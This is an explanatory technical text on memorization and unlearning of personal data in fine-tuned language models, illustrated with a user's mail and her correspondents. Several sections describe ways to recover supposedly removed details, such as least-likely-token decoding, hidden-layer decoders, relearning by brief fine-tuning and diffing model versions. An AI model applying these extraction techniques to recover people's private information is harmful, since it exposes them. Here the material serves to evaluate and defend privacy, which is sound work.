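A model has memorized a detail if it can reproduce the detail because it trained on text containing it, not because the detail is easy to guess. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model memorizes details that it reads but never has to write. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to write follow-up plans from a collection of 26,306 German hospital reports, which included people's names that the model did not have to produce. They then gave the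 model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and checked whether it completed the name.

Before fine-tuning, the model completed names correctly 25 times. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average rose to 46, though these included only 14 different names, about as many as before. The change was clearer in the 3B version. In a broader count, without the first letter as a hint, it produced 1,236 different names from the collection, up from 558 before fine-tuning. The model may therefore retain something from Jonas's messages even when they are used only as background and never as text to imitate.

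Szep and colleagues compared four ways to reduce the problem. These included differential privacy, which adds noise during training; preference training, which teaches the finished model to favour versions of the text with names masked; and unlearning, which suppresses a sample of names after training. The table shows averages for the 1B model.

| Method | Task score | Correct completions |
|---|---|---|
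| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 46 |
| Differential privacy | 0.70 | 27 |
| Unlearning | 0.70 | 29 |
| Preference training | 0.72 | 31 |

The remaining method, a penalty on names during training, made the model complete more names correctly, with 6,841 correct completions in the one run reported. Differential privacy cut correct completions by about 40% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, almost to the 25 recorded before the model was trained on the reports. The ranking of the methods changed with an 8B model. Preference training left only 3 correct completions and differential privacy left 50, compared with 48 after ordinary fine-tuning.

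In *TRAP* (2026), Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues looked for the training choices that cause memorization. They split each collection in half, trained one model on each half, and compared the probabilities the two models gave to the same sensitive detail. Both models learn what the halves have in common, such as how people write addresses. If the model that saw a record gives that record's details a much higher probability than the other model does, it has probably memorized them.

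Memorization increased with a higher learning rate (the step size η), a smaller collection and longer training. It kept rising until training had run about ten times as long as the model needed to reach its best predictions on unseen text. Stopping when those predictions were best prevented much of the memorization but not all of it, because that stopping point depends on average performance. In one test, 1% of 2,000 examples asked for a four-digit number that appeared nowhere else. The model memorized these numbers more strongly than when it trained on those examples alone. It kept improving on the other 99% with further passes through the data, and every pass repeated the numbers. Jonas's house number is the same kind of detail, because nothing else in Mara's mail predicts it.

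Memorized information can also fade and come back. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on names and email addresses from the mail of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The models recalled fewer addresses after further training on unrelated text, but GPT-2 Medium still produced 42 of the 100 tested. After the researchers fine-tuned it on the 50 of its own guesses to which it assigned the highest probability, it produced 63. A matched model that had never seen the 100 addresses produced 13 both before and after the same update, so the update had revived information from the earlier training. Work addresses often follow from a name, and the effect was much weaker when the pairings were random. Even so, Mara can't rely on new messages to make the model forget Priya's old ones.

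### When harmless training makes a model indiscreet

Fine-tuning can also affect how a model treats information that isn't in its weights. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) generated 3,000 office requests with two answers each. In one answer, the assistant asked the user before drawing on emails or files. In the other, it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. It didn't give private information to outsiders in either. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the answers that asked first and another on the answers that didn't. They tested both copies on 493 situations in which an assistant has to decide whether to pass on someone's information, such as a bank customer's balance to the banker's son.

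GPT-4.1 decided correctly in 91% of the situations both before fine-tuning and after training on the cautious answers, but in only 6% after training on the eager ones. Three of the six models, however, lost 10 to 16 percentage points after training on the cautious answers.

Training on ordinary conversations also lowered accuracy, but by less. A public set of emotional conversations lowered it by 20% to 24% relative to the original model, while training on school maths problems made almost no difference. When the researchers added irrelevant personal profiles to the emotional conversations, the drop for GPT-4o-mini grew from 24% to 33%. Scores on standard tests of safety and general ability hardly fell, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the loss of accuracy.

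In another test, the models could read stored memories. One invented user's memories covered a divorce, therapy sessions and a suspended professional licence. The user wanted a message asking a team lead for a different project. The original GPT-4.1 gave a changed work schedule as the reason. The version trained on eager answers left out the divorce but mentioned the user's reduced hours and "the licensing situation".

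Mara's mail is mostly emotional conversation and personal detail. If she fine-tunes a model on it, her restriction on her father's messages may stop working reliably, even if the memory store is unchanged. Removing one correspondent's messages probably wouldn't fix this, because the effect seems to come from the text's general character. Goel and colleagues reduced the drop for GPT-4o-mini from 24% to 15% by removing the 10% of examples that most weakened the model's handling of privacy. Newer models may be less affected, but Mara should still retest her restrictions after every round of fine-tuning.

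### Keeping people out of the training data

A person is easiest to remove if the model never trained on them. Mara can keep facts in the memory store, where software can find and delete them, and fine-tune only for style. She would choose a few hundred of her own messages, replace the names, places, dates and numbers, and train on those.

Training on all of her own messages gives the model more to learn from and leaves out other people's messages. But her replies can still reveal their news, as in "Are the new tablets any better?" The software would also have to omit the messages she was answering, since Szep and colleagues found traces of text that a model had been given only as input. The model would then learn her writing style without learning how she responds to what people tell her.

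Stripping names breaks many of the links between a fact and a person, but software will miss some nicknames, and some facts identify a person without a name, such as "the only vet in the village". Replacing every "Priya" with the same label, such as "Person 17", also keeps everything about her connected, so one message that reveals who Person 17 is exposes the rest.

For messages that do go into training, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a penalty on memorization, also called TRAP. For each token x_t it uses the difference

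a_t = log p_θ(x_t | earlier tokens) − log p_ref(x_t | earlier tokens),

where p_ref comes from a reference model trained on the other half of the data. The software adds w · max(0, a_t − c) to the ordinary training error, with a weight w and a threshold c. If w is 1, a token stops influencing the weights once its difference exceeds the threshold. Nobody has to mark which details are sensitive. In the test with the rare four-digit numbers, the penalty brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model at very little cost in accuracy.

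However, the finished model has learned from only half the data, and nobody has tested the method against an attacker who adapts to it. Mara would also have to split her mail by correspondent. If Priya's messages were in both halves, both models would learn her phone number and the difference between them would be small.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

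P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differentially private training must be about as likely to produce any particular kind of model whether or not a given record is in the collection. To achieve this, the software limits how far one record can move the weights in a training step and then adds random noise. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

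The table above used ε = 6. Since e⁶ is about 400, the guarantee alone would allow some outcomes to be about 400 times more likely with the record than without it, although the protection measured in practice can be better. If each message is one record, the guarantee for Priya's 100 messages together has 100ε in place of ε, which makes it useless. The software would have to treat everything from one correspondent as a single record and add more noise.

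That noise hurts performance on small collections. The task score fell from 0.72 to 0.70 on the 26,306 hospital reports, but from 0.86 to 0.55 on a set of 2,553 pathology reports. Mara has more than 2,553 messages, but most are far shorter than a medical report.

Differential privacy also falls short of deletion because it limits a record's influence without reducing it to zero, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning*. If ε and δ were both zero, no record would have any influence, and the model couldn't learn from the data.

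### Retraining without Priya

The surest way to remove Priya's influence from a model is exact unlearning, which retrains the affected part of the model without her messages. Bourtoule and colleagues require the unlearning procedure to produce each possible model with the same probability as if the deleted data had never been in the collection. Comparing two models' weights can't show whether the procedure meets this standard, because training twice on the same data usually gives different weights.

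For one user, retraining everything may be practical. If Mara's messages average 30 words, they total about 600,000 words, and one data-centre GPU could probably train an adapter on that much text in well under an hour. For larger jobs, *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that four successive rounds of adapter training took about 12 hours on four H100 GPUs for an 8B model, and a full day for a 14B model. A provider with millions of users, or with one model trained on many users' data, needs a method that takes less computation.

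Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA training for this purpose. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The software divides the data into shards, with each item in exactly one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and these models exchange no information.
3. It divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the weights before each addition.
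4. To answer a question, it asks all the models and combines their answers, for example by voting.
5. To delete an item, it finds the item's shard, goes back to the weights saved before the item's slice, and retrains from there without the item.

With 20 shards, deleting one item takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. Slicing reduces that by at most a third on average, but requires storing more copies of the weights.

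Splitting the data also makes each model weaker, because it learns from less. In image tests, accuracy on simple tasks fell by more than five percentage points once there were more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a harder task, the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 16 points on average, or 12 when the software averaged the models' probabilities instead of counting their votes. The loss was much smaller, about four points with ten shards, when the models started from one already trained on other images. Fine-tuning on Mara's mail resembles this last case, since the model can already write before it sees her messages.

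### Priya's 100 messages

SISA saves time when few items need deleting. If the software distributes Mara's 20,000 messages at random over 20 shards, each of Priya's messages has a 95% chance of missing a given shard. All 100 miss it with probability

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%, so nearly every shard needs retraining. For a batch of K deletions from N items in S shards, Bourtoule and colleagues give the expected number of items to process as

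N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

For Priya this comes to about 19,780 messages, compared with 19,900 for full retraining. The benefit generally disappears above roughly three deletions per shard, or 60 deletions across 20 shards.

If the software instead keeps each correspondent's messages together, it has to retrain one shard, on the 900 of its 1,000 messages that remain. But suppose Priya also wants 30 messages from other people removed because they mention her. If they are scattered at random, each of the other 19 shards has a probability of 0.95^30, or about 21%, of containing none of them. On average, 15 of those shards need retraining as well as hers.

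| Arrangement | Shards to retrain | Messages to process |
|---|---|---|
| No shards | Everything | 19,900 |
| 20 random shards | 19.9 on average | About 19,780 |
| 20 shards by correspondent | 1 | 900 |
| The same, with 30 scattered mentions | About 16 | About 15,800 |
| Colleagues together, with all 30 mentions in her shard | 1 | 870 |

The software should therefore put people who talk about each other in the same shard. Most remarks about Priya probably come from other colleagues, so one shard for the whole office would contain those remarks. The software could keep the few remarks from elsewhere in the memory store instead of training on them.

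Mara can also assign people to shards by how likely they are to ask for removal. Bourtoule and colleagues tried putting the data most likely to need deletion into fewer, smaller shards. This reduced retraining on average, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. Mara could give Jonas and her former colleagues small shards of their own and put her closest friends in larger ones.

### Adapters for people and groups

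Instead of training a whole model for each shard, the software can train an adapter. In the most common kind, LoRA, the original weights W₀ stay fixed and training changes only two much smaller tables of numbers, A and B. As Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, the adapted weights are

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where r is the length of the shorter side of A and B, and α scales the change. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 8, the adapter has about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W₀.

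Mara could have a separate adapter for each group, such as family, friends and her old office. When she writes to her sister, the assistant loads only the family adapter. If Jonas has his own adapter, the provider can remove what the model learned from his messages by deleting one file, without retraining.

Training a separate adapter for each of 200 correspondents would work badly. A hundred short messages are too few to learn much from, and the results in *TRAP* suggest that the model would memorize more of each one. The adapters would also be hard to combine. Running them all for every answer is slow, and *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) notes that methods for merging their weights usually lose accuracy as the number of tasks grows. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, concludes that adapters and better ways of dividing the data make exact unlearning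 more efficient, but that the basic trade-off remains.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes S³T, a method that makes it possible to switch off part of an adapter. S³T trains the adapter for one layer of the model on slice 1 of the training data, freezes that part, then trains the adapter for another layer on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If someone in slice 3 asks for deletion, the software switches off the adapter layers trained at stage 3 and later. The earlier ones can stay on because they weren't trained on slice 3.

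Anyone in slice 1 affects every layer, so Mara should put the people most likely to leave in the last slice. S³T can also train several copies with the slices in different orders and use whichever copy keeps the most layers after a deletion. The extra copies require more training at the start but reduce interruptions later.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested the training method on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights, using a public set of instructions. Before any deletion, accuracy on nearly every test of knowledge and reasoning was within two percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning, and the largest loss was 3.3 points. They measured deletion time only on small images, where 1,000 requests took 2.8 times as long with SISA as with S³T, and 25 times as long with full retraining after each request. How well a language model writes after losing several layers of its adapter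 is still unknown.

### What breaks the guarantee

Exact unlearning works only if the software has a record of everything that Priya's messages influenced. Merging can make that record incomplete. It adds BA permanently to W₀ so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Deleting the adapter file then changes nothing, because its content is already in the main weights. The provider can go back to a saved copy of W₀, or subtract BA if it has kept the exact numbers. Subtraction no longer works if training continued after the merge, since every later step started from weights that Priya's messages had already shifted.

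Group threads break the rule that each item belongs to one shard. An email about a leaving party may contain remarks from Priya, Jonas and Mara's sister, and each reply may quote all the earlier ones. The software should remove quoted text and keep each thread in a single shard, with a list of everyone who appears in it. If it put everyone who had ever shared a thread into the same shard, one wedding invitation could merge family, friends and colleagues, and the shards would be useless. Leaving threads that cross groups out of training is simpler, and the assistant can still look them up in the memory store.

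Many providers also train personalized models in stages. Suppose a provider trains an adapter in January and updates it every month with new mail. If Priya's messages were in the January data, they influenced the weights that every later version started from. Deleting her messages from the archive and continuing with the June version isn't exact unlearning, even if she has written little since January. The provider has to return to the weights from before January and repeat the training from January onward without her messages. It must also delete the intermediate versions it saved, including any SISA checkpoints trained on her data.

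Synthetic data can carry Priya's influence into a model that never trained on her messages. A provider might have a model write thousands of emails in Mara's style and train a new adapter on them, perhaps to avoid using the originals. The invented emails are still derived from the originals, and some may repeat Priya's projects or phone number. Li and colleagues cite research by Akkus and colleagues showing that fine-tuning on generated text can make personal information easier to extract. To remove Priya exactly, the provider has to delete the invented emails that depend on her messages, generate new ones with a model that never saw those messages, and retrain the new adapter.

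As with summaries in a memory store, the provider therefore has to record the identifiers of the messages, the starting weights and any generated text used to train each adapter. Without this record, the provider can still retrain from the original model if Mara's remaining messages are available.

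## Removing a person from a model that has already been trained

A provider can't always retrain the affected part of a model or delete an adapter, because the model may serve millions of people, or nobody may have recorded which messages went into it. The provider can instead adjust the existing weights, which is called approximate unlearning. Suppose a provider trained a model like this partly on Mara's mail, and Jonas asks to have his phone number removed. The number appeared in one message: "My new number is 555 0142, so ring me after six."

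### From a request to new weights

The provider would go through five steps:

1. Gather a forget set, the text whose influence should go.
2. Gather a retain set, a sample of the text whose influence should stay.
3. Choose an objective, a formula that rewards the model for doing badly on the forget set and normally on the retain set.
4. Train briefly on that objective.
5. Test whether the number has gone and whether everything else still works.

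The forget set has to match what the model has memorized. *Confess What You Know* (2026) shows that an incomplete set leaves memorized data behind, while adding data the model never learned does little for forgetting and damages other abilities. So the provider should first ask the model about Jonas in many ways to see what it can produce. For Jonas's phone number, the forget set might contain his message giving it, Mara's reply repeating it, and some rewordings. The retain set should include other people's phone numbers, or the model may learn to get every number wrong.

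Most methods use the same general loss:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ).

Training adjusts the weights θ to minimize L, and λ sets how strongly the retain set counts. L_retain is usually either the ordinary training error on the retain set or a penalty for predicting differently from the original model there. The methods differ mainly in L_forget.

### What each method does to the phone number

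Gradient ascent runs the original training backwards. Let x be "My new number is", y the digits that follow, and p_θ(y | x) the probability the model gives them. The forget loss is

L_forget = log p_θ(y | x),

so every step makes "555 0142" less likely after those words. The logarithm has no lower limit, and the training has no reason to stop once the number is unlikely enough. It can go on until the model writes nonsense.

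Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. It compares the current model with the original one, p₀, using r = log(p_θ(y | x) / p₀(y | x)):

L_forget = −(2/β) · log σ(−βr), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

At the start, r is 0 and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. After that, the push is 2σ(βr) times as strong. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it falls to about two thirds of its original strength when the number has become 1,000 times less likely, and to 40% when the number has become a million times less likely.

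Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to minimize

‖h_θ(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h_θ(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²,

where h_θ is the hidden state in the current model, h₀ the one in the original, u a random direction, c its length and α the weight on the retain set. The hidden states for Jonas's sentence turn into something meaningless, so the later layers have nothing from which to work out the digits. "Ring me after six" suffers the same fate unless the provider leaves it out of the forget set.

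Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" when someone asks for the number, but the model may be just as likely to complete the number once it starts writing the digits.

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, propose stopping the unlearning once the original tokens no longer dominate their most likely alternatives. If each of the seven digits is one token and none has a probability above 0.1, the model produces the whole number with a probability of at most 0.1⁷, or one in ten million, which is the chance of guessing it at random. Their method also stops suppressing a token once it has fallen below the threshold, which matters for the recovery tests below.

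### Nineteen methods on one company's mail

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 removal methods on material much like Mara's. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on personal details from the Enron emails, such as email addresses. They then tried to remove the personal details, giving each method only part of the list. Afterward, they tried to recover the details in three ways: asking for each one directly, asking with a few examples in the prompt, and asking again after fine-tuning the model on 50 examples.

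The table shows the percentage of listed details that each attack recovered when the methods received 20% of the list. The last column is a score for answering questions about the news articles.

| Model | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5 | 29.9 | 60.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the details | 0.0 | 5.0 | 13.1 | 26.7 |
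| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 54.3 | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 23.8 |
| Preference training towards refusals | 0.0 | 30.6 | 66.0 | 10.0 |
| "I don't know" answers | 16.7 | 32.6 | 67.7 | 29.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 8.4 |

After gradient ascent or NPO, a little fine-tuning brought back more than half of the details, although both methods appeared to have worked when the model was only asked questions. For 15 of the 19 methods, results from the first and last attacks differed by more than 50 percentage points. The retrained model is the fair comparison, and even that model reached 13.1%, probably because work addresses often follow a pattern that a model can learn from 50 examples.

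RMU came closest to that level. Its recovery rates after fine-tuning ranged from 16.5% to 20.3%, depending on how much of the list it received and whether the detail was on the list. However, its score on news questions dropped severely, from 27 to about 8. Little of this damage showed up on a test of general knowledge, where its score fell by only about two points.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the layers each method changes. After NPO, the hidden states were almost identical to the original model's until layer 24 of 28, so the method had mostly changed how the model turns its knowledge into words. RMU changed them from layer 20. The researchers' own variant also starts at layer 20, but moves the hidden states towards those of the model before fine-tuning rather than in a random direction. It kept the news score at 27.7 and reduced recovery to 34.1% for listed details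 and 30.4% for unlisted ones. This is the better compromise, though recovery is still more than twice the rate for the retrained model.

### Who else gets forgotten

The model forgot unlisted details almost as much as listed ones. After gradient ascent, for example, fine-tuning recovered 54.3% of the listed details and 54.7% of the unlisted ones. Chen and colleagues asked what determined which unlisted details the model forgot.

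The first test found practically no correlation (r = −0.04) between how much the model forgot an email address and whether its owner had corresponded with people on the removal list. A link seemed possible because forgetting one person might affect what the model knows about their correspondents, just as forgetting France might affect what it knows about Paris. For one of the best-connected people in the email network, the model became about 40 times *more* likely to produce the address.

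Gradient similarity predicted forgetting much better, with r = 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. Each detail has a gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the weights. If J is Jonas's number and K is someone else's, one step of gradient ascent on J with step size η changes the error on K by approximately

η · ∇L_K · ∇L_J.

The more closely the gradients for J and K point the same way, the more the model forgets K along with J. For small steps this follows from calculus, so some correlation was to be expected. The experiment also found that the gradients are unrelated to the social network.

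Removing Jonas's details may therefore make the model forget details about other people. If Mara's plumber once wrote "My new number is 555 0178", removing Jonas's number could damage the plumber's, because the sentences containing them train the model in nearly the same way. Details about Jonas's sister might be unaffected, even though she wrote to him every week. The provider also can't count on the model forgetting Jonas's tablets or his flat along with his number, so it has to put each detail in the forget set. Before it starts, it could calculate which other details have the most similar gradients and add those to the retain set.

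In *PrivUn*, the spread was welcome because the unlisted details were private too. Removing the 10% of details with the most typical gradients worked about as well against fine-tuning as removing a random 50%. But even the smallest lists in the study contained 5% of the details, so removing a single person may have weaker side effects.

### Finding the number at the bottom of the list

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested what an auditor with full access to the weights can recover. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, until both had memorized every detail. Then they used five unlearning methods to remove one kind of detail for five or twenty people.

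By ordinary standards some of the results looked perfect. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, one model answered a question about a postcode with a string of sevens, sixes and eights. The auditor then supplied the beginning of the right answer, "Taylor Zimmerman's address postcode is", and at each position t chose the *least* likely character of the right type:

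v_t = argmin p(v | question, beginning of the answer, v₁ … v_{t−1}), with v limited to letters or digits as the format requires.

This produced N5J2E7, the correct postcode. Across the forget set, the auditor recovered up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes, scored by matching characters.

The trick works because gradient ascent overshoots. In a model that has never seen Jonas's number, each of the ten digits has a probability of roughly 0.1 at each position. Gradient ascent might push the correct digit down to 0.0001. The correct digit is then as easy to identify as before, because it is now the least likely instead of the most likely. To forget it, the model would have to return its probability to about 0.1, the same as the others. Hu and colleagues saw the overshoot develop during training, with the reversed answers getting better as the model's normal answers got worse.

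Methods that teach a model to refuse still leave the correct answer ranked above other answers. After such training, the error for birth years was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.03 when the auditor supplied the start of the answer, allowed only digits, and took the most likely digit as usual.

The postcodes were harder to recover after NPO, as expected from its weakening push. Choosing the most likely or least likely characters revealed little, but searching through many probable postcodes came closer to the correct one than the same number of random guesses. The reversed method did no better than chance on models retrained without the data, so it was detecting a real trace of the data in the unlearned models.

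The attack's requirements limit who could use it against Jonas. The auditor needs his name, the format of the answer, and the probabilities of individual tokens, which a chat window doesn't show. The models had seen each fact in four question-and-answer pairs, 30 times over, so a number from a single message might be harder to find. But the researchers used only simple attacks. When they made the unlearning more aggressive, it sometimes defeated the auditor, but the model lost much or all of its ability to answer other questions.

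### Why compression revealed little

Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer possible values, so that it fits on a laptop or phone. Hu and colleagues cite research by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues showing that compression can bring back general knowledge a model had supposedly forgotten. It brought back very little about the invented people. After gradient ascent with the drift penalty, the error for birth years was 0.85 both before and after compression to four bits per weight, while the reversed method reduced it to 0.07 without compression.

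The likely reason is the size of the changes to the weights. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.512 to 0.514 and compression rounds both values to 0.5, the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. Methods designed to preserve general knowledge often make such small changes. Unlearning that turns fluent answers into strings of digits moves the weights much further, so rounding doesn't undo it. Compression also blurred the trace at the bottom of the list, so the reversed method mostly worked less well on four-bit models.

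Scoring may also contribute. A model that partly retains a historical event can earn partial credit for a rough answer, but a partly retained insurance number earns little because most of its digits are wrong. Hu and colleagues didn't separate these explanations. A provider shouldn't treat a clean test result after compression as evidence that a phone number has been removed.

### What the inner layers still hold

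A model can retain the information in its hidden states even when its output probabilities look right. The final step uses a hidden state h to compute a score for every token, Wh + b, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If moving h in some direction raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. Anything the model stores along that direction therefore remains in its hidden states without affecting its answers.

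In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of forgotten material in a model's hidden states by training a small decoder on each layer to write out answers. They trained each decoder on 80% of the forgotten material and tested it on the rest. In one example, after unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the decoder on a layer near the end produced the correct answer, 2005. With most unlearning methods, some hidden layers leaked more than the model's answers did. This was true of RMU, which had looked safe in earlier multiple-choice tests.

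Some of this may be guessing. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *TULIP* that a model that had not been trained on a set of fictional authors could still predict 61% of the tokens in answers about them, since much of any answer is ordinary language. When they copied a single hidden state into it from a model that had been trained on those authors, it predicted every token correctly. The knowledge was therefore complete before the last layers, and even a model without that knowledge could decode it.

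Both groups built defenses on these findings. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders during unlearning and penalized the model for any information the decoders could extract. They tested this on news articles, measuring how closely the model could reproduce them on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 56.3. NPO reduced this to 0.3, but further training on a small part of the articles raised it to 41.5. The new method reduced the score to 0.9, and further training raised it to 26.8. This was the best result of the six methods, but a short training run still recovered nearly half of the original score.

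For each token, *TULIP* finds the earliest layer from which the correct token stays the model's top choice, and removes the part of that layer's hidden state that points to the token. On one 8-billion-weight model, it scored 0.97 for forgetting two authors and 0.72 for forgetting twenty, while NPO scored 0.81 and 0.00. The score is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model with a retrained one, so a high value means the test didn't detect a difference between them. Such tests detect smaller differences when there are more questions, which may account for part of the drop between two authors and twenty.

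### Small requests, and one after another

The invented authors come from TOFU, a standard benchmark that contains 200 of them. Removing two authors means removing 40 question-and-answer pairs, while Jonas may want only one phone number removed. Information is easier to hide when the set is small. In *PrivUn*, a removal list covering 5% of the details was enough to bring direct recovery below 1%, although fine-tuning still brought back 50% to 70%. Developers are also tempted to overtrain on small sets. Hu and colleagues needed up to 180 passes over 20 question-and-answer pairs to suppress five people's postcodes.

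Repeated removal requests do more harm. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, removed ten TOFU authors in five requests of two. The table shows the model's score on everything it was meant to keep, which started at 0.60.

| Method | After 1 request | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
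| Gradient ascent with projection | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| NPO with projection | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| "I don't know" answers | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| "I don't know" answers with projection | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The researchers' remedy is projection, for which the software saves a compact description, after each request, of the directions that the forgotten text occupied in each layer's inputs. If P is the projection onto those directions and G is the next update to the layer, the software applies G(I − P) instead of G, which leaves the layer's response to the earlier text unchanged. The provider can therefore protect Jonas's deletion without keeping his messages when Priya makes her request. But each request uses up directions, so fewer remain for later requests. Belieni and colleagues tested only five requests, on models of up to 3 billion weights, and didn't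 try to recover the deleted information by fine-tuning.

*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, with up to 300 requests to forget in a row. Plain gradient ascent ruined a model with 8 billion weights by the 60th request. The paper's own system skips repeated text, picks a gentler or harsher method for each request, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that request. After 300 requests, a model using this system still solved 57% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 59% for a model trained without the forgotten data. It matched that model less closely on the material itself, scoring 0.73 out of 1 on what it should forget and 0.71 on what it should keep.

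Requests from Mara's correspondents would resemble each other, since many would concern addresses and phone numbers. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists such similarity among the difficulties of real requests, and finds that damage from earlier removals makes later ones more harmful. Skipping repeated text is risky here because two messages that begin "My new number is" can be nearly identical but contain different private numbers, so Xu and colleagues add a second check.

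The provider can also collect requests and process them together, which *ICCU* (2026) treats as the normal practice. That reduces the number of updates, but the provider has a month to answer Jonas, so it can't wait long for other requests.

### When Mara keeps training, or keeps the model

If the provider removes Jonas's number in June and fine-tunes on Mara's new mail in July, the July training may bring it back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless text can restore forgotten content, and attributes much of the effect to similar sentence structure in the two. Mara's new messages will contain plenty of sentences like "My new number is". The fine-tuning attack in *PrivUn* used only 50 examples, and many people write more messages than that in a week. The provider would have to repeat its tests after every update, and often repeat the unlearning too.

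If the model runs on Mara's laptop, the unlearning has to run there too. *ZK-APEX* (2025) calls existing methods "prohibitively expensive" on such devices. It proposes a less demanding method that also produces a mathematical proof that the device carried out the update correctly, which a provider can check without seeing the personalized weights. The proof does not show whether the update removes the number. *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025) applied an earlier version of the idea to image models and left language models for later work.

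A laptop also tends to keep old copies of files. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) warns that someone who can query the model from before and after unlearning can reconstruct the deleted text from the difference. An automatic backup of the June model would therefore expose what the provider removed. Mara gains little from such an attack, since she can look up Jonas's number in her mailbox, but someone who later obtains the laptop without the mailbox password could use it to recover the number. Accepting that risk makes little sense when the adapter is small enough to retrain in an hour.

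### If outsiders never hold the weights

Defenders of these methods can reply that most of the attacks assume access that ordinary people don't have. If the model runs on the provider's servers and users only exchange text with it, nobody outside can pick the least likely digit or attach a decoder to layer 28. Jonas only needs his number never to appear. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", accepts that keeping a model from disclosing something is often enough when the aim is only to control its output. The survey *SoK* likewise describes suppression as a more pragmatic alternative to removal, which is hard to guarantee.

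Suppression also has practical advantages. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and redirects the model's hidden states whenever a question resembles an entry on a list derived from the forgotten data. It handled ten removal requests in a row, and the provider can inspect or reverse each one. But the list itself needs protection, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it.

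The reply is strong for a closed model if the provider really keeps it closed. Withholding the weights isn't enough if customers can fine-tune the model through an online service, which Chen and colleagues point out could restore private details. The provider would also have to withhold token probabilities and limit repeated questions. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, the model scored 80.6 out of 100 for leakage even after unlearning with their own method, compared with 96.4 before.

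Suppressing Jonas's number still does not erase it from the model. The European regulators' test for anonymous models also covers what the provider itself could extract, and the provider holds the weights. If an employee could recover the number with a few lines of code, it would be hard to argue that the model no longer contains it. The suppression rule that EU member states have proposed would help the provider only if it became law and retraining counted as technically impossible. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) asks developers who can only filter a model's inputs and outputs to state whether they are claiming suppression or removal. The provider should tell Jonas the same thing. If it has run NPO on his number, it can tell him that the assistant is unlikely to repeat the number, but not that the number has been removed.

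## Changing a fact inside a trained model

Unlearning aims to remove a fact without replacing it. After a separation or a job change, Mara often needs the old fact replaced with a new one. Suppose her model has learned from her mail that her partner is Jonas, and her partner is now Elias. In a memory store, the software would close one record and open another. Inside the model, the software has to find the weights that produce "Jonas" and change them so that they produce "Elias".

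### Finding where the model keeps the fact

Many editing methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced. They first used causal tracing to find out which parts of a model matter when it recalls a fact. For "Mara's partner is", the tracing would work like this:

1. The software runs the sentence normally and records every hidden state while the model answers "Jonas".
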